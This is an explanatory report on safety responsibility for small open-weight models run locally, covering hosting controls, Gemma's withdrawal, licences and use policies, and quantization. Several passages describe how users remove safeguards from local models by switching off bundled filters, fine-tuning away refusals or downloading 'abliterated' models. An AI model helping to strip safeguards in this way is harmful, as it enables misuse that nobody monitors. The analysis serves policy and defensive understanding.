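# Who is responsible for safety when small open-weight AI models run locally

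## Small open models on local machines and what is lost without a hosting provider

A language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one through a website or app that sends their text to a company's servers, where the model computes an answer. Some developers also publish finished models as files that anyone can download and run on a personal computer, with no further contact with the developer. These are usually called open-weight models, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The smallest, with fewer than about 4 billion parameters, run on an ordinary laptop or phone, and software companies now build them into code editors, browsers and mobile operating systems.

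A hosting provider, a company that runs a model on its own servers, sees every request. It can block requests, keep a record of them, and ban customers who misuse the service. A model running on a laptop has no hosting provider, so preventing harm falls to the other people who handle the model between its release and its use, some of whom don't know of each other.

### What the file contains

A language model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate how probable each possible next token is given the text so far. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, over a very large body of text, until the model predicts well. The developer then publishes the weights as a long list of numbers, with short instructions for combining them.

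A model fresh from that process will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore add safety tuning, further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer others responsibly. A refusal is ordinary output, such as "I can't help with that", which safety tuning has made the most likely continuation of a harmful request. Researchers measure the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as the ability to write French or Python, not in a separate safety mechanism, so anyone who can change those numbers can alter it, on purpose or by accident.

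People who download models change the numbers all the time, mostly for dull reasons. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Fine-tuning is further training of a released model on new data; its cheap form, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. File sizes show why quantization is so popular. On Hugging Face, a widely used site for downloading models, the user prithivMLmods, in *Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-GGUF*, offers a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters as a 3.09-gigabyte file at 16 bits per weight and as a 986-megabyte file in a 4-bit format. (Exactly four bits each would come to about 750 megabytes. The format keeps some of the weights at higher precision.)

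### Which models are small, and where they run

Whether a model has "under 4 billion parameters" can depend on how they are counted. The smallest model in Gemma 4, the open family that Google released in April 2026, is called E2B, where the E stands for "effective". Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion effective parameters in it and 5.1 billion in total. The difference comes from lookup tables that hold a small embedding, a short list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary at each layer of the model. These tables are large, but the model only looks up the few entries it needs, so E2B needs about as much computation as a 2-billion-parameter model. It still takes up the disk space of a 5-billion-parameter model, and it counts as one under any rule based on total parameters.

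It makes sense to treat E2B as small but not 26B A4B, a model from the same family, because a phone can hold the first and would struggle with the second. 26B A4B activates only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters at a time, which would put it under the cutoff for small models, but the machine still has to hold all of them. That takes over 12 gigabytes at 4 bits, compared with about 2.6 for E2B.

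Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, lists phones, the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano among the hardware that runs E2B offline. The last two are cheap single-board computers that hobbyists and manufacturers put into robots and appliances. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) described Gemma 4 as the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, a model due later that year that would be built into Android phones. Android and iOS users can already install AI Edge Gallery, an app that runs entirely on the device, according to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*.

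Browsers have also begun to run small models locally. Microsoft's developer guide *Prompt API* describes a preview feature of the Edge browser that lets any website send text to Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. Edge downloads the model the first time a site calls it, then shares that copy among all sites. The feature needs a graphics processor with at least 5.5 gigabytes of memory, which rules out many laptops. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) previewed a smaller model, Aion-1.0-Instruct, that can run without a graphics processor, and planned to publish it on Hugging Face in July. Firefox uses a much smaller model. Mozilla's *Exploring on-device AI link previews in Firefox* describes a feature that summarises a linked page with SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters.

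In code editors, the model's typical job is completion, which means proposing the next few lines as the programmer types. A fast small model suits this better than a slower, more capable one. OpenVINO's *Visual Studio Code Local Assistant*, a guide to Intel's software for running models, gives that reason for choosing Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and has the reader convert it to 4 bits. ggml-org, the group behind the popular local runner llama.cpp, recommends a half-billion-parameter model from the same family for its own editor plugins. Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, which is old in this field, but it is still in use, and copies will work for as long as anyone keeps them. JetBrains, a large maker of code editors, bundles local completion models into its products. Users can also plug in any open model through Ollama or LM Studio, two programs that run downloaded models, according to JetBrains' *Next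 edit suggestions now generally available* (2025).

### From the developer to the user

The model developer is the organisation that trains a model and releases its weights. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, stores the weights and distributes copies. A modifier, such as prithivMLmods, compresses, retrains or otherwise changes the weights, then uses the result or passes it on. A model may go through several modifiers in turn. A product maker builds the model into a tool, app or device, which often reaches the user through an app store or extension marketplace.

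One party can have several of these roles. Microsoft, for example, trains Phi-4-mini, builds it into Edge and distributes Edge, but the model gets its instructions from websites Microsoft may never have looked at.

A hypothetical but ordinary case helps distinguish the parties. A company of six people sells an extension for a popular code editor. It downloads an open model with 3 billion parameters from a repository and fine-tunes it with LoRA on examples of code in the style its customers like. It then merges the resulting adapter into the model's weights and stores them at 4 bits per weight, which shrinks the model from 6 gigabytes to under 2. The company packages the file with the extension and publishes it through the editor's marketplace. The only servers it runs are for its website and billing page. The company is both a modifier and a product maker, and the original model's developer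 does not know the company exists.

Real products are similar. For example, Sweep publishes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The model is built on Qwen2.5-Coder, quantized to 8 bits, and returns a prediction on a laptop in under half a second.

### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a coding assistant for a program that secretly records everything typed on another person's computer and sends it away.

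On a hosted service, each request comes from an account. The provider has an email address for the user, often a payment card, and sometimes more if it verifies customers' identities. An input filter, which is a classifier that looks for forbidden requests, can block the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model receives it along with the provider's standing instructions, and safety tuning may lead the model to refuse. If the model complies anyway, an output filter checks the reply before the user sees any of it.

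A hosting provider keeps a log of users' requests. A single request for a keystroke recorder could come from a computer security student, but forty rewordings of it in one evening look more suspicious. Only someone with the log can see that pattern, and the provider can respond by banning the account. If users find a wording that gets past all the filters, the provider can patch or withdraw the model, and the change applies to every customer's next request.

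In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model and restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the update flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering that model, but it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. Hosting providers have this and other controls over the models they host, though they may neglect to use them.

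Now a customer of the six-person company types the same request into the extension. The editor passes the text to another process on the same laptop, which loads the model file and computes a reply, so nothing leaves the machine. Safety tuning is the only protection from the hosted route that comes with the weights, and the LoRA training and 4-bit storage may have weakened it. Any other protections depend on what the company shipped and what the customer chooses to keep.

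| Control | Hosted service | Extension on a laptop | What the user can do about it locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Provider requires one | Company can require a licence key for the extension | Run the model file in another program, which needs no key |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them on its servers | Present only if the company bundled them | Switch them off or go around them |
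| Safety tuning | In the weights | In the weights, as fine-tuning and quantization left it | Fine-tune it away, or swap in another model |
| Log | Provider holds it | Stays on the laptop unless the company adds reporting | Delete it; block the reporting |
| Ban | Provider closes the account | Company can cancel the key | Keep using the file |
| Patch or withdrawal | One change reaches everybody | Company publishes an update | Decline the update, or stay offline |

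The pattern in the last column arises because the customer controls the folder that holds the model file. Once the company gives up a server, it can no longer log use centrally, ban users or recall the model. The product maker can still provide filters and updates, but it may do so badly or not at all, and the customer can undo both.

Browser makers keep some control over the models their products run locally. Microsoft decides which model Edge uses, and Edge automatically deletes the model when free disk space drops below 10 gigabytes. Firefox gives users more control by letting them see and remove each on-device model, although Windows Report's *Firefox Lets Users Remove On-Device AI Models for Smart Tab Grouping* adds that the browser will download a model again when a feature needs it. Both companies can replace a faulty model through a normal browser update, but they can't do anything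 about a separate copy of Phi-4-mini or SmolLM2 that someone downloaded from Hugging Face.

Ordinary security is also weaker without a hosting provider. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Small Language Models Create New Security Risks*, Dana Neustadter of the chip-design firm Synopsys observed that a model on a personal device mostly lacks the professional IT staff who guard a data centre. If malware replaces the extension's model file with a doctored one, only the customer is in a position to notice.

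A bundled filter mainly protects people who are not trying to get past it. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, an overview by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says that users can trivially disable safeguards that ship with a model. It still rates them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for product makers. That seems right for the extension, since most customers want their code finished and will never look for the folder. The minority who want an unrestricted model hardly need to tamper with this one, because others are easy to find. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a word for models whose refusals someone has cut out) turns up about 7,000 models that users have altered to remove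 their safeguards.

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper about the most powerful open-weight models, and the urgency they express is about those models. The losses they list also apply to small models, because each results from users having the model file, whatever its size. One of these losses directly affects responsibility. Open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often across borders, and each round makes it harder to work out who introduced a harmful behaviour and who should be accountable for it. If the six-person company's model produces something dangerous, the fault could lie in the original training, the LoRA examples, the compression, or a file that a stranger altered before the company downloaded it.

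### Google's withdrawal of Gemma from AI Studio

In the autumn of 2025, Google was offering its Gemma models both as files to download and as a service through AI Studio, a website where developers try out models on Google's servers. Someone asked Gemma whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. Nusca (2025) reported in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* that Blackburn said the model had made up an allegation of sexual misconduct and links to fake news articles supporting it.

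Google announced on 31 October 2025 that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, though accounts of the case often place the withdrawal in November. VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* quotes the company's posts on X. Google explained that AI Studio is a tool for developers and that users have to attest they are developers, but other people had been asking Gemma factual questions anyway. It said it had never meant the model for consumers. To end the confusion, Google closed access through AI Studio, the route members of the public were most likely to use. It kept Gemma available to developers through its API, so hosted access did not stop completely.

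On 21 November Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote again to Google's chief executive. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), published by her office, gives the main passages. She argued that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the hundreds of applications into which developers had already exported the same weights. She was correct about this, although she was the injured party and her letter is a polemic with a good deal about political bias. The UK AI Security Institute also says that a developer cannot roll back an open-weight release. Blackburn demanded that Google shut its models down until it can control them. Google could do this for Gemini, its hosted flagship, but not for copies of Gemma on other people's disks.

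Blackburn also wrote that Gemini, asked the same question, did not invent an allegation. She took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the safeguards. The inference is weaker than it looks, because Gemini is a different and larger system. It may have done better because of its size or because it can look things up, as well as because of any filter. Neither Nusca nor VentureBeat reported which size of Gemma gave the false answer. Her complaint is still partly right if the difference came from filters or search, because Google adds those on its servers and a person who downloads Gemma does not get them.

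Even when a developer cannot recall an unsafe model, it can limit the model's spread by ending downloads and make it obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Google did something like the second when it released Gemma 4 five months later. Google DeepMind reported that models of every size produced "minimal policy violations" and did much better than Gemma 3 in tests without any filters, which is how a model runs when downloaded on its own. It gave no figures for this in the model card, where it also encouraged developers to add their own safeguards. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, and the new release left those copies and variants unchanged.

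Google made the two largest Gemma 4 models available in AI Studio at launch. It directed people who wanted the two smallest to AI Edge Gallery, the app that runs them on a phone.

### Work that has to come before release

Since nobody can recall the weights of a released model, developers have to do most of their safety work before release. Casper and colleagues collected 16 unsolved technical problems in this area and sorted them by stage of a model's life. Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, and train the model to resist later tampering. Before release, they can attack their own model with fine-tuning and other modifications to find out what a hostile downloader could get from it. They can release the model to a limited group before the public. They can also build ways to trace a model after release, such as watermarks in the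 weights or tests that show which models were derived from which.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated a similar list and judged two items most important: curating the training data and audits with full access to the weights. They called the ratings best guesses. Tamper-resistant training did poorly in both accounts. The Institute found that current methods fail after dozens of training examples and a few minutes of work.

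The priorities on this list shift somewhat for small models. An audit that includes hostile fine-tuning should be cheap for a model that fits on a laptop, so cost is a poor reason to leave it out. Tracing matters more because there are so many variants. Some kinds of staged release make little sense. In a split deployment, for example, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server and releases the rest, which preserves some control but removes the main reason for running a small model locally.

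### Privacy, offline use, and how much harm a small model can do

People have good reasons to run models without a hosting provider. Microsoft promises that what users enter into the Edge model never leaves the device, that the feature works offline once the download is complete, and that nobody pays a cloud bill. A programmer whose contract forbids sending a client's code to outsiders can use a local assistant where a hosted one would need a legal review. JetBrains' *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac*, which announces a local coding agent, presents having "no vendor in the loop" as the main selling point for some teams, since it leaves them no vendor's data policy to read. That agent's model has 27 billion parameters and needs a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, so it is local but not small. The lack of a provider's log makes the keystroke thief harder to catch, but it also protects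 the privacy of everyone else who types into the extension.

Permanence also has benefits. When Gemma disappeared from AI Studio, Google did not tell VentureBeat whether developers' existing projects there were safe. Developers with a local copy could keep using the model regardless. More broadly, the UK AI Security Institute credits open-weight models with making AI more transparent, allowing outsiders to test it, and reducing market concentration. Casper, who spends most of his talk on the dangers of these models, says it is hard to overstate how beneficial the models are.

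Google DeepMind's own results for Gemma 4 show that E2B is much less capable than the 31-billion-parameter version. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, E2B scored 43.4 percent and the larger model scored 84.3 percent. On Tau2, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, the scores were 24.5 and 76.9. JetBrains, which has a larger model to promote, says small models help with only a limited set of simple tasks. Someone who wants expert help with a weapon or a serious computer intrusion would get little from E2B and could download a much stronger open model instead. For harms of that kind, a missing filter matters less on a small model than on a large one.

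That reassurance will not last long, however. In the same results, E2B scores slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B, a model from about a year earlier with several times as many parameters, on the science questions (43.4 to 42.4) and clearly higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (44.0 to 29.1). It still trails on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The comparison favors E2B because Google ran the older model without step-by-step reasoning. Even allowing for that, phones in 2026 were starting to run models with capabilities that had required a workstation in 2025.

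Some harms also require very little ability. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, which says offenders prefer open image generators because they run offline on the device, where moderators have few chances to see anything. The same does not automatically apply to code assistants, but these image generators show that a model far from the frontier can do grave damage when nobody monitors its use. Other harms come from a lack of ability. Gemma's fabricated claim about a senator was an error, and small models make more factual errors than large ones. The six-person company is probably more likely to hear from a customer whose product shipped with a security hole the model suggested than from the victim of a keystroke recorder.

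## Licences, use policies and model cards

When the six-person company downloads its model, up to three documents come with the weights. The licence lets the company copy, change and redistribute the model under certain conditions. The model card describes the model, its test results and its known faults. Some developers add an acceptable use policy, which Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines as a developer's policy on how people can and cannot use a model. A use policy has little legal force by itself and matters most when the licence makes it a term. Common licences differ on whether they do this.

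### What the main licences require

| Licence | Limits on use | What someone who passes the model on must include |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Copyright notice and licence text |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Licence text, notices on changed files, existing attribution notices |
| Llama 3.2 Community License | Meta's use policy; special permission for firms with over 700 million monthly users | Copy of the agreement, attribution file, "Built with Llama", a name starting with "Llama" for a retrained model |
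| Gemma Terms of Use (models before Gemma 4) | Google's Prohibited Use Policy | Copy of the terms, notice file, notices on changed files, the use restrictions as a binding term |
| OpenRAIL-M | A list inside the licence | Copy of the licence, the use restrictions as a binding term |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are open-source software licences that predate the models they now cover. Both allow any use, including commercial use, and their conditions mostly concern notices. For example, section 4 of the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache 2.0 License* requires redistributors to put "prominent notices stating that You changed the files" on any files they modified, which MIT does not require.

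Meta's Llama 3.2 family includes text models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. Meta wrote its own licence for the family, the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), which makes the use policy part of the licence with the words "hereby incorporated by reference into this Agreement". Anyone who breaks the policy therefore breaks the licence, and Meta can terminate it and require them to delete the model.

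Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans crime, malware, weapons development, military uses, impersonation and the operation of critical infrastructure, among other things. It also bans action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", a clause absent from the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*. On a plain reading, the clause covers anyone who removes the refusal behaviour from a Llama 3.2 model and uploads the result.

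Google went further than Meta in requiring that restrictions be passed on with the model. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which still govern the older Gemma models, anyone who passes on a model must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" covering it, and must tell recipients about them. Each recipient is meant to promise the previous one to obey the same restrictions. The terms also cover some models that contain no Gemma weights. If a company trains its own small model on text that Gemma 3 generated, so that it performs similarly to Gemma 3, the new model counts as a derivative.

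Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists the uses that Google bans for its Gemma models. The list resembles Meta's, but it also bans sexually explicit content and automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in areas such as finance and housing. Google kept the right to update the policy, so it could in principle add a ban after a product has shipped.

Responsible-AI licences, or RAILs, use the same chain but put the restrictions in the licence itself. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives as its main examples the licences of BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stable Diffusion's licence restricts some medical and legal uses, in addition to the usual restrictions on crime and deception.

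### Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0

On 2 April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma models with a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0. Google explained that developers wanted clear, familiar terms and should be able to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The choice also has regulatory consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act reduces some duties for models under a free and open-source licence.

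Suppose the six-person company had built its extension on a Gemma 3 model. Its customer agreement would have needed a binding clause with Google's use restrictions. The company would also have had to tell customers about that clause, give them a copy of Google's terms, and include a text file with a notice worded by Google. If it then moved to Gemma 4, it could drop these requirements, but it would still have to include a licence text, now Apache's, and mark the files it had changed. The old terms would still apply to customers who stayed on the old version of the extension.

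Google also gave up its rights under the earlier terms to restrict use of Gemma "remotely or otherwise" and to terminate the licence of anyone who broke those terms. The right to restrict use remotely was never very useful against a copy stored on a laptop. An Apache licence is irrevocable, except that anyone who sues over patents loses their patent licence.

Google DeepMind names no prohibited-use policy in the model card for Gemma 4 E2B. Product makers previously had to pass on a list of forbidden uses, but now Google DeepMind only encourages developers to add safeguards suited to their product.

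Google still imposes use rules on its hosted API and its health models. In the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked what was allowed when running Gemma 4 through AI Studio, and was told that Google's API terms and a prohibited use policy apply because the user is calling Google's servers and has not downloaded the weights. The health models have a separate policy, Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

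Meta has since made a similar change. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model for local use, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the model's size as 30 billion parameters, which is far too big to count as small. But the two American developers best known for custom terms have now released open models without them. The older Llama models are still under their old licence.

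### The 500 most-downloaded models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched each model card for safety-related words and recorded whether the model had a use policy and a licence.

| What the model had | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
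| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The figure for safety fields is probably too high, because some of the search terms are very broad. The researchers drew the terms from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. "Capabilities" counts towards information security, and any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These are the two most common categories in the results, with 288 and 256 models. A card that mentioned a model's "multilingual capabilities" but not safety would count towards both. The counts of cards, policies and licences don't have this problem.

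Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent of the sample, including 223 models under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Almost all the use policies came with custom licences such as Llama's or with Gemma's terms. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance-related words a model card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than most, while cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, tended to contain little about it.

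All these data predate Gemma 4. Gemma models made up 3.4 percent of the sample and counted towards the 21.2 percent with a use policy. Without their use policy, the share would have been 17.8 percent. People will keep downloading the older Gemma models for a while, but as they switch to Gemma 4 the share with a use policy should fall, unless other developers start writing use policies.

A model card's weakness is that it describes only one set of weights, while people keep modifying the model to make new ones. Hugging Face's page for the base version of Gemma 4 E2B has listed 97 fine-tuned versions, 43 quantized versions and 26 adapters. Google DeepMind's safety results cover none of these. If the six-person company ships a modified version but copies the original card into its documentation, the documentation will describe the wrong model.

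Chae and colleagues found that cards often contain vague warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without details of any testing. They propose a standard safety card on which a developer would list the models a new model is derived from, the safety tuning it received and how often it refused harmful requests in tests. Anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to test it again and update the card. That would suit the extension well, since only the company has the final file before customers do. But nothing obliges the company to fill in the card or to do so truthfully, and the researchers accept that developers have reasons to make their own models look safer than they are. They also note that their scheme, designed for repositories, may need changes for on-device models.

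### Whether a use policy binds the user

Suppose a customer uses the extension to write the keystroke recorder, and the model's developer wants to hold somebody to its use policy. The company, the customer and a stranger who gets hold of the file are each in a different position.

A contract needs agreement, and Meta's licence takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or when they use or distribute the model. If the company clicked the button on Meta's site, it would struggle to deny that it agreed. If it took a 4-bit copy from another user's page on Hugging Face, Meta would have to argue that using the file counted as agreement. It would be harder still to show that the customer agreed, since they installed an editor extension and may never have heard of Llama.

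Terms can sometimes bind users who had notice of them but never clicked to accept, though Chae and colleagues point out that US courts are wary of this. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms that the bookseller had merely linked on its web pages. A use policy in a text file deep in an extension's folder seems even less likely to bind a user. The company could have repeated the developer's restrictions in its own customer agreement, as Google's old terms required, but companies often don't pass such restrictions on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that 35.5 percent of the moves from a model into an application dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms, so the contracts no longer carried those clauses through to users.

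The licence may also contradict the policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and does not mention the policy in their model cards. Chae and colleagues therefore left Qwen, which made up 19.2 percent of their sample, out of their count of use policies. They argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow for such a policy, because it grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for redistribution. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source most of the software world follows, also forbids licences from restricting use in particular fields. A company that had read the licence and the model card could fairly say that nobody had told it about any forbidden uses.

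(Chae and colleagues add that section 9 of the Apache licence makes acceptance unnecessary. This looks like a slip. Section 9, in the copy on ManualsLib, is about warranties that a redistributor chooses to offer. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.)

Copying a protected work without permission infringes copyright, so the owner can attach conditions to that permission and enforce them even against people who never agreed to them. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court let an open-source programmer rely on this in a dispute over model-railway software. But copyright protects human authorship, and a training run sets a model's weights automatically. Chae and colleagues therefore think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question. If they are right, the developer has to rely on contract law and can only pursue people who agreed to the licence.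 The same doubt would weaken the conditions in the Apache and MIT licences, which are also copyright licences.

A developer can't enforce even a binding policy against a breach it doesn't know about. When a customer runs the model locally, there is no hosting provider to notice a breach, so only the customer sees it. Meta offers an email address for reporting violations, but the only person likely to report one is the customer who committed it.

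A company that clicked through Meta's licence is probably bound by it. Its customer is bound only if the company wrote the restrictions into its own terms and showed them properly. The restrictions are very hard to enforce against someone who copies the model file off the customer's laptop.

### The alleged military use of Llama

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits use for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and the Llama 3 and 3.2 policies repeat the words. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite the ban. It concludes that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than anything in the licence.

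The case illustrates how hard a licence can be to enforce even after an alleged breach becomes public. The clause was explicit, and Meta is one of the richest companies in the world. It could terminate the licence, demand that the users delete their copies, and sue in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the Llama 3.2 licence. But these steps probably wouldn't remove the model from a Chinese military computer.

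Meta can also waive its ban on military use. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for prohibited uses and promises to consider each request. The clause is therefore partly a way for Meta to choose its military users, although an army can still use the model without asking.

Licence terms can still work in other cases. A foreign state is one of the hardest defendants to enforce them against. The six-person company has more reason to comply, because it wants to keep its registered address, its payment processor and its listing in an editor's marketplace.

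### What the terms can still do

The South Korean telecoms firm SK Telecom publishes a *Llama 2 Community License Guide*, which covers the use policy, the 700-million-user limit and the model names allowed. The guide is good evidence that licence terms change behaviour in firms with lawyers. But even a careful reader can easily go wrong, because the guide approves the name "CustomLLM-Llama2-7B", and a name on that pattern would breach the Llama 3.2 licence, which requires "Llama" to come first.

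Chae and colleagues accept that litigation will be rare and rely instead on measures that repositories could take. Repositories could make people acknowledge safety information before a download, take reports of misuse, give well-documented models more prominence, and remove models that users have repeatedly linked to misuse. A written policy helps with removal because people can cite it in a complaint, although each repository also has its own rules. A takedown doesn't affect existing copies, but it probably deters casual users.

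The policy can also set a norm for people who don't intend harm. A programmer at the six-person company who reads that the policy forbids malware may think to test for it. How much difference this makes is unknown. Chae and colleagues list as an open question whether better documents and licences reduce misuse, and they suggest comparing misuse rates across models with different terms.

The terms also burden lawful users, who are the people most likely to obey them. Meta, for example, bans the use of Llama 3.2 for the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". A customer at a railway company who uses the extension to tidy up a timetable program is probably fine, but if the program controls signals, it's hard to say. The customer's legal department might ban the extension to be safe, while the person writing the keystroke recorder keeps using it.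 Google's case for Apache rests on avoiding such doubts. It is fairly strong for small models, which seldom give a criminal much that other downloads don't.

Chae and colleagues instead propose a revised Apache licence that includes a use policy as an exhibit. This would remove the contradiction in Qwen's documents, but the revised licence would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and so would lose the familiarity that makes developers choose Apache.

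### The extension under two licences

Suppose the company can choose between two 3-billion-parameter models, one under Apache 2.0 and the other from the Llama 3.2 family. Either way, it modifies the model as before and ships the file inside the extension.

Under Apache 2.0 it must:

- give every customer a copy of the licence;
- state prominently that it changed the model file (a text file beside the weights is the obvious way, though the licence was written with source code in mind);
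- keep the original attribution notices, and include the text of the developer's NOTICE file if there is one.

This takes about an afternoon. App makers already do it for other software. For example, the attribution file for Verizon's Gizmo app on Android collects the licence notices of its open-source components. However, the company may have to find the licence text itself. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, the Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out that the repository for Gemma 4 E4B named the licence in its metadata but did not include the text. The Apache Software Foundation advises including the licence file.

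Under the Llama 3.2 licence it must:

- give every customer a copy of Meta's agreement, and include a notice file with Meta's attribution line;
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on its website, in the extension or in the documentation;
- begin the name of its fine-tuned model with "Llama";
- obey the use policy, and not allow others to use the model for anything on the list;
- tell users about any known dangers of its AI system;
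- cover Meta against claims by third parties that arise from its use or distribution of the model;
- delete the model and stop using it if Meta terminates the licence for a breach.

The 700-million-user limit is not a worry for six people.

Under Meta's agreement, a company must not "allow" its customers to write malware, but Meta doesn't specify what that requires. It might mean a filter, a clause in the customer contract, or only that the company should act when it learns of a case. Meta's agreement doesn't expressly require a safety test before release.

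The duty to disclose covers known dangers. If the company tests its 4-bit file and finds that it refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, it should tell customers. But a company could satisfy the wording by never testing, which would leave it with less to disclose. A safety rule should encourage testing instead. The Apache licence doesn't create this incentive, but only because it has no disclosure duty.

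### Disclaimers and people who never agreed

All of these licences disclaim warranties. Meta and Google supply their models "as is" and make the licensee solely responsible for deciding whether the model suits its purpose. If the model's suggestions are so poor that customers demand refunds, the company is therefore unlikely to recover the lost sales from Meta. Such disclaimers are normal for free software, whose developers would otherwise risk unlimited claims over something they gave away. They apply only as far as the law permits, as the licences state.

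A disclaimer is a term between two parties, so it cannot take away a third party's rights. Suppose the extension suggests login code with a security hole. A customer who makes booking software for clinics accepts the suggestion, and a thief later uses the hole to steal patients' records. The patients have not accepted a licence from Meta, the extension company or anyone else in the chain, so the disclaimers do not stop them from suing any of them. Whether they would win depends on the law of negligence and product liability and on how far each party contributed to the harm.

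The wording of the licences reflects this limit. In the old Gemma terms, Google disclaims being "liable to you", meaning the person who accepts the terms. Meta's indemnity clause, which covers "any claim by any third party", would be pointless if outsiders could not bring claims. If a patient sued Meta over the extension and won, Meta could use the clause to ask the six-person company to reimburse it. Apache 2.0 has no such general indemnity. Under its section 9, the company has to protect the original developers only if it offers customers a warranty or takes on extra liability, and then only against claims that result from that promise.

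The Llama licence formally shifts the cost of an injury from Meta to the licensee. But a six-person company can pay only about as much as its bank balance and insurance cover, so a patient with a large claim would still have good reason to pursue Meta.

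## How quantization affects safety tuning

The six-person company ships its model at 4 bits per weight, but the model's developer tested refusals at 16 bits. Nobody has tested the file customers get. Researchers who have compared quantized models with their originals disagree about how quantization affects refusals. Two studies published in June 2026 led to nearly opposite advice, and a more tightly controlled study from November helps explain how their results could differ.

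### Rounding a block of weights

A quantization program divides the weights into small blocks, usually of 32 to 128 weights, and rounds each block separately. Four bits can represent 16 values, so in a simple scheme the program spaces 16 levels evenly from the lowest weight in the block to the highest, then rounds each weight to the nearest level. For example, if the lowest weight in a block is −0.30 and the highest is 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart.

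| Original weight | Stored level (0 to 15) | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 7 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |
| −0.08 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| −0.21 | 2 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.19 | 10 | 0.20 | +0.01 |

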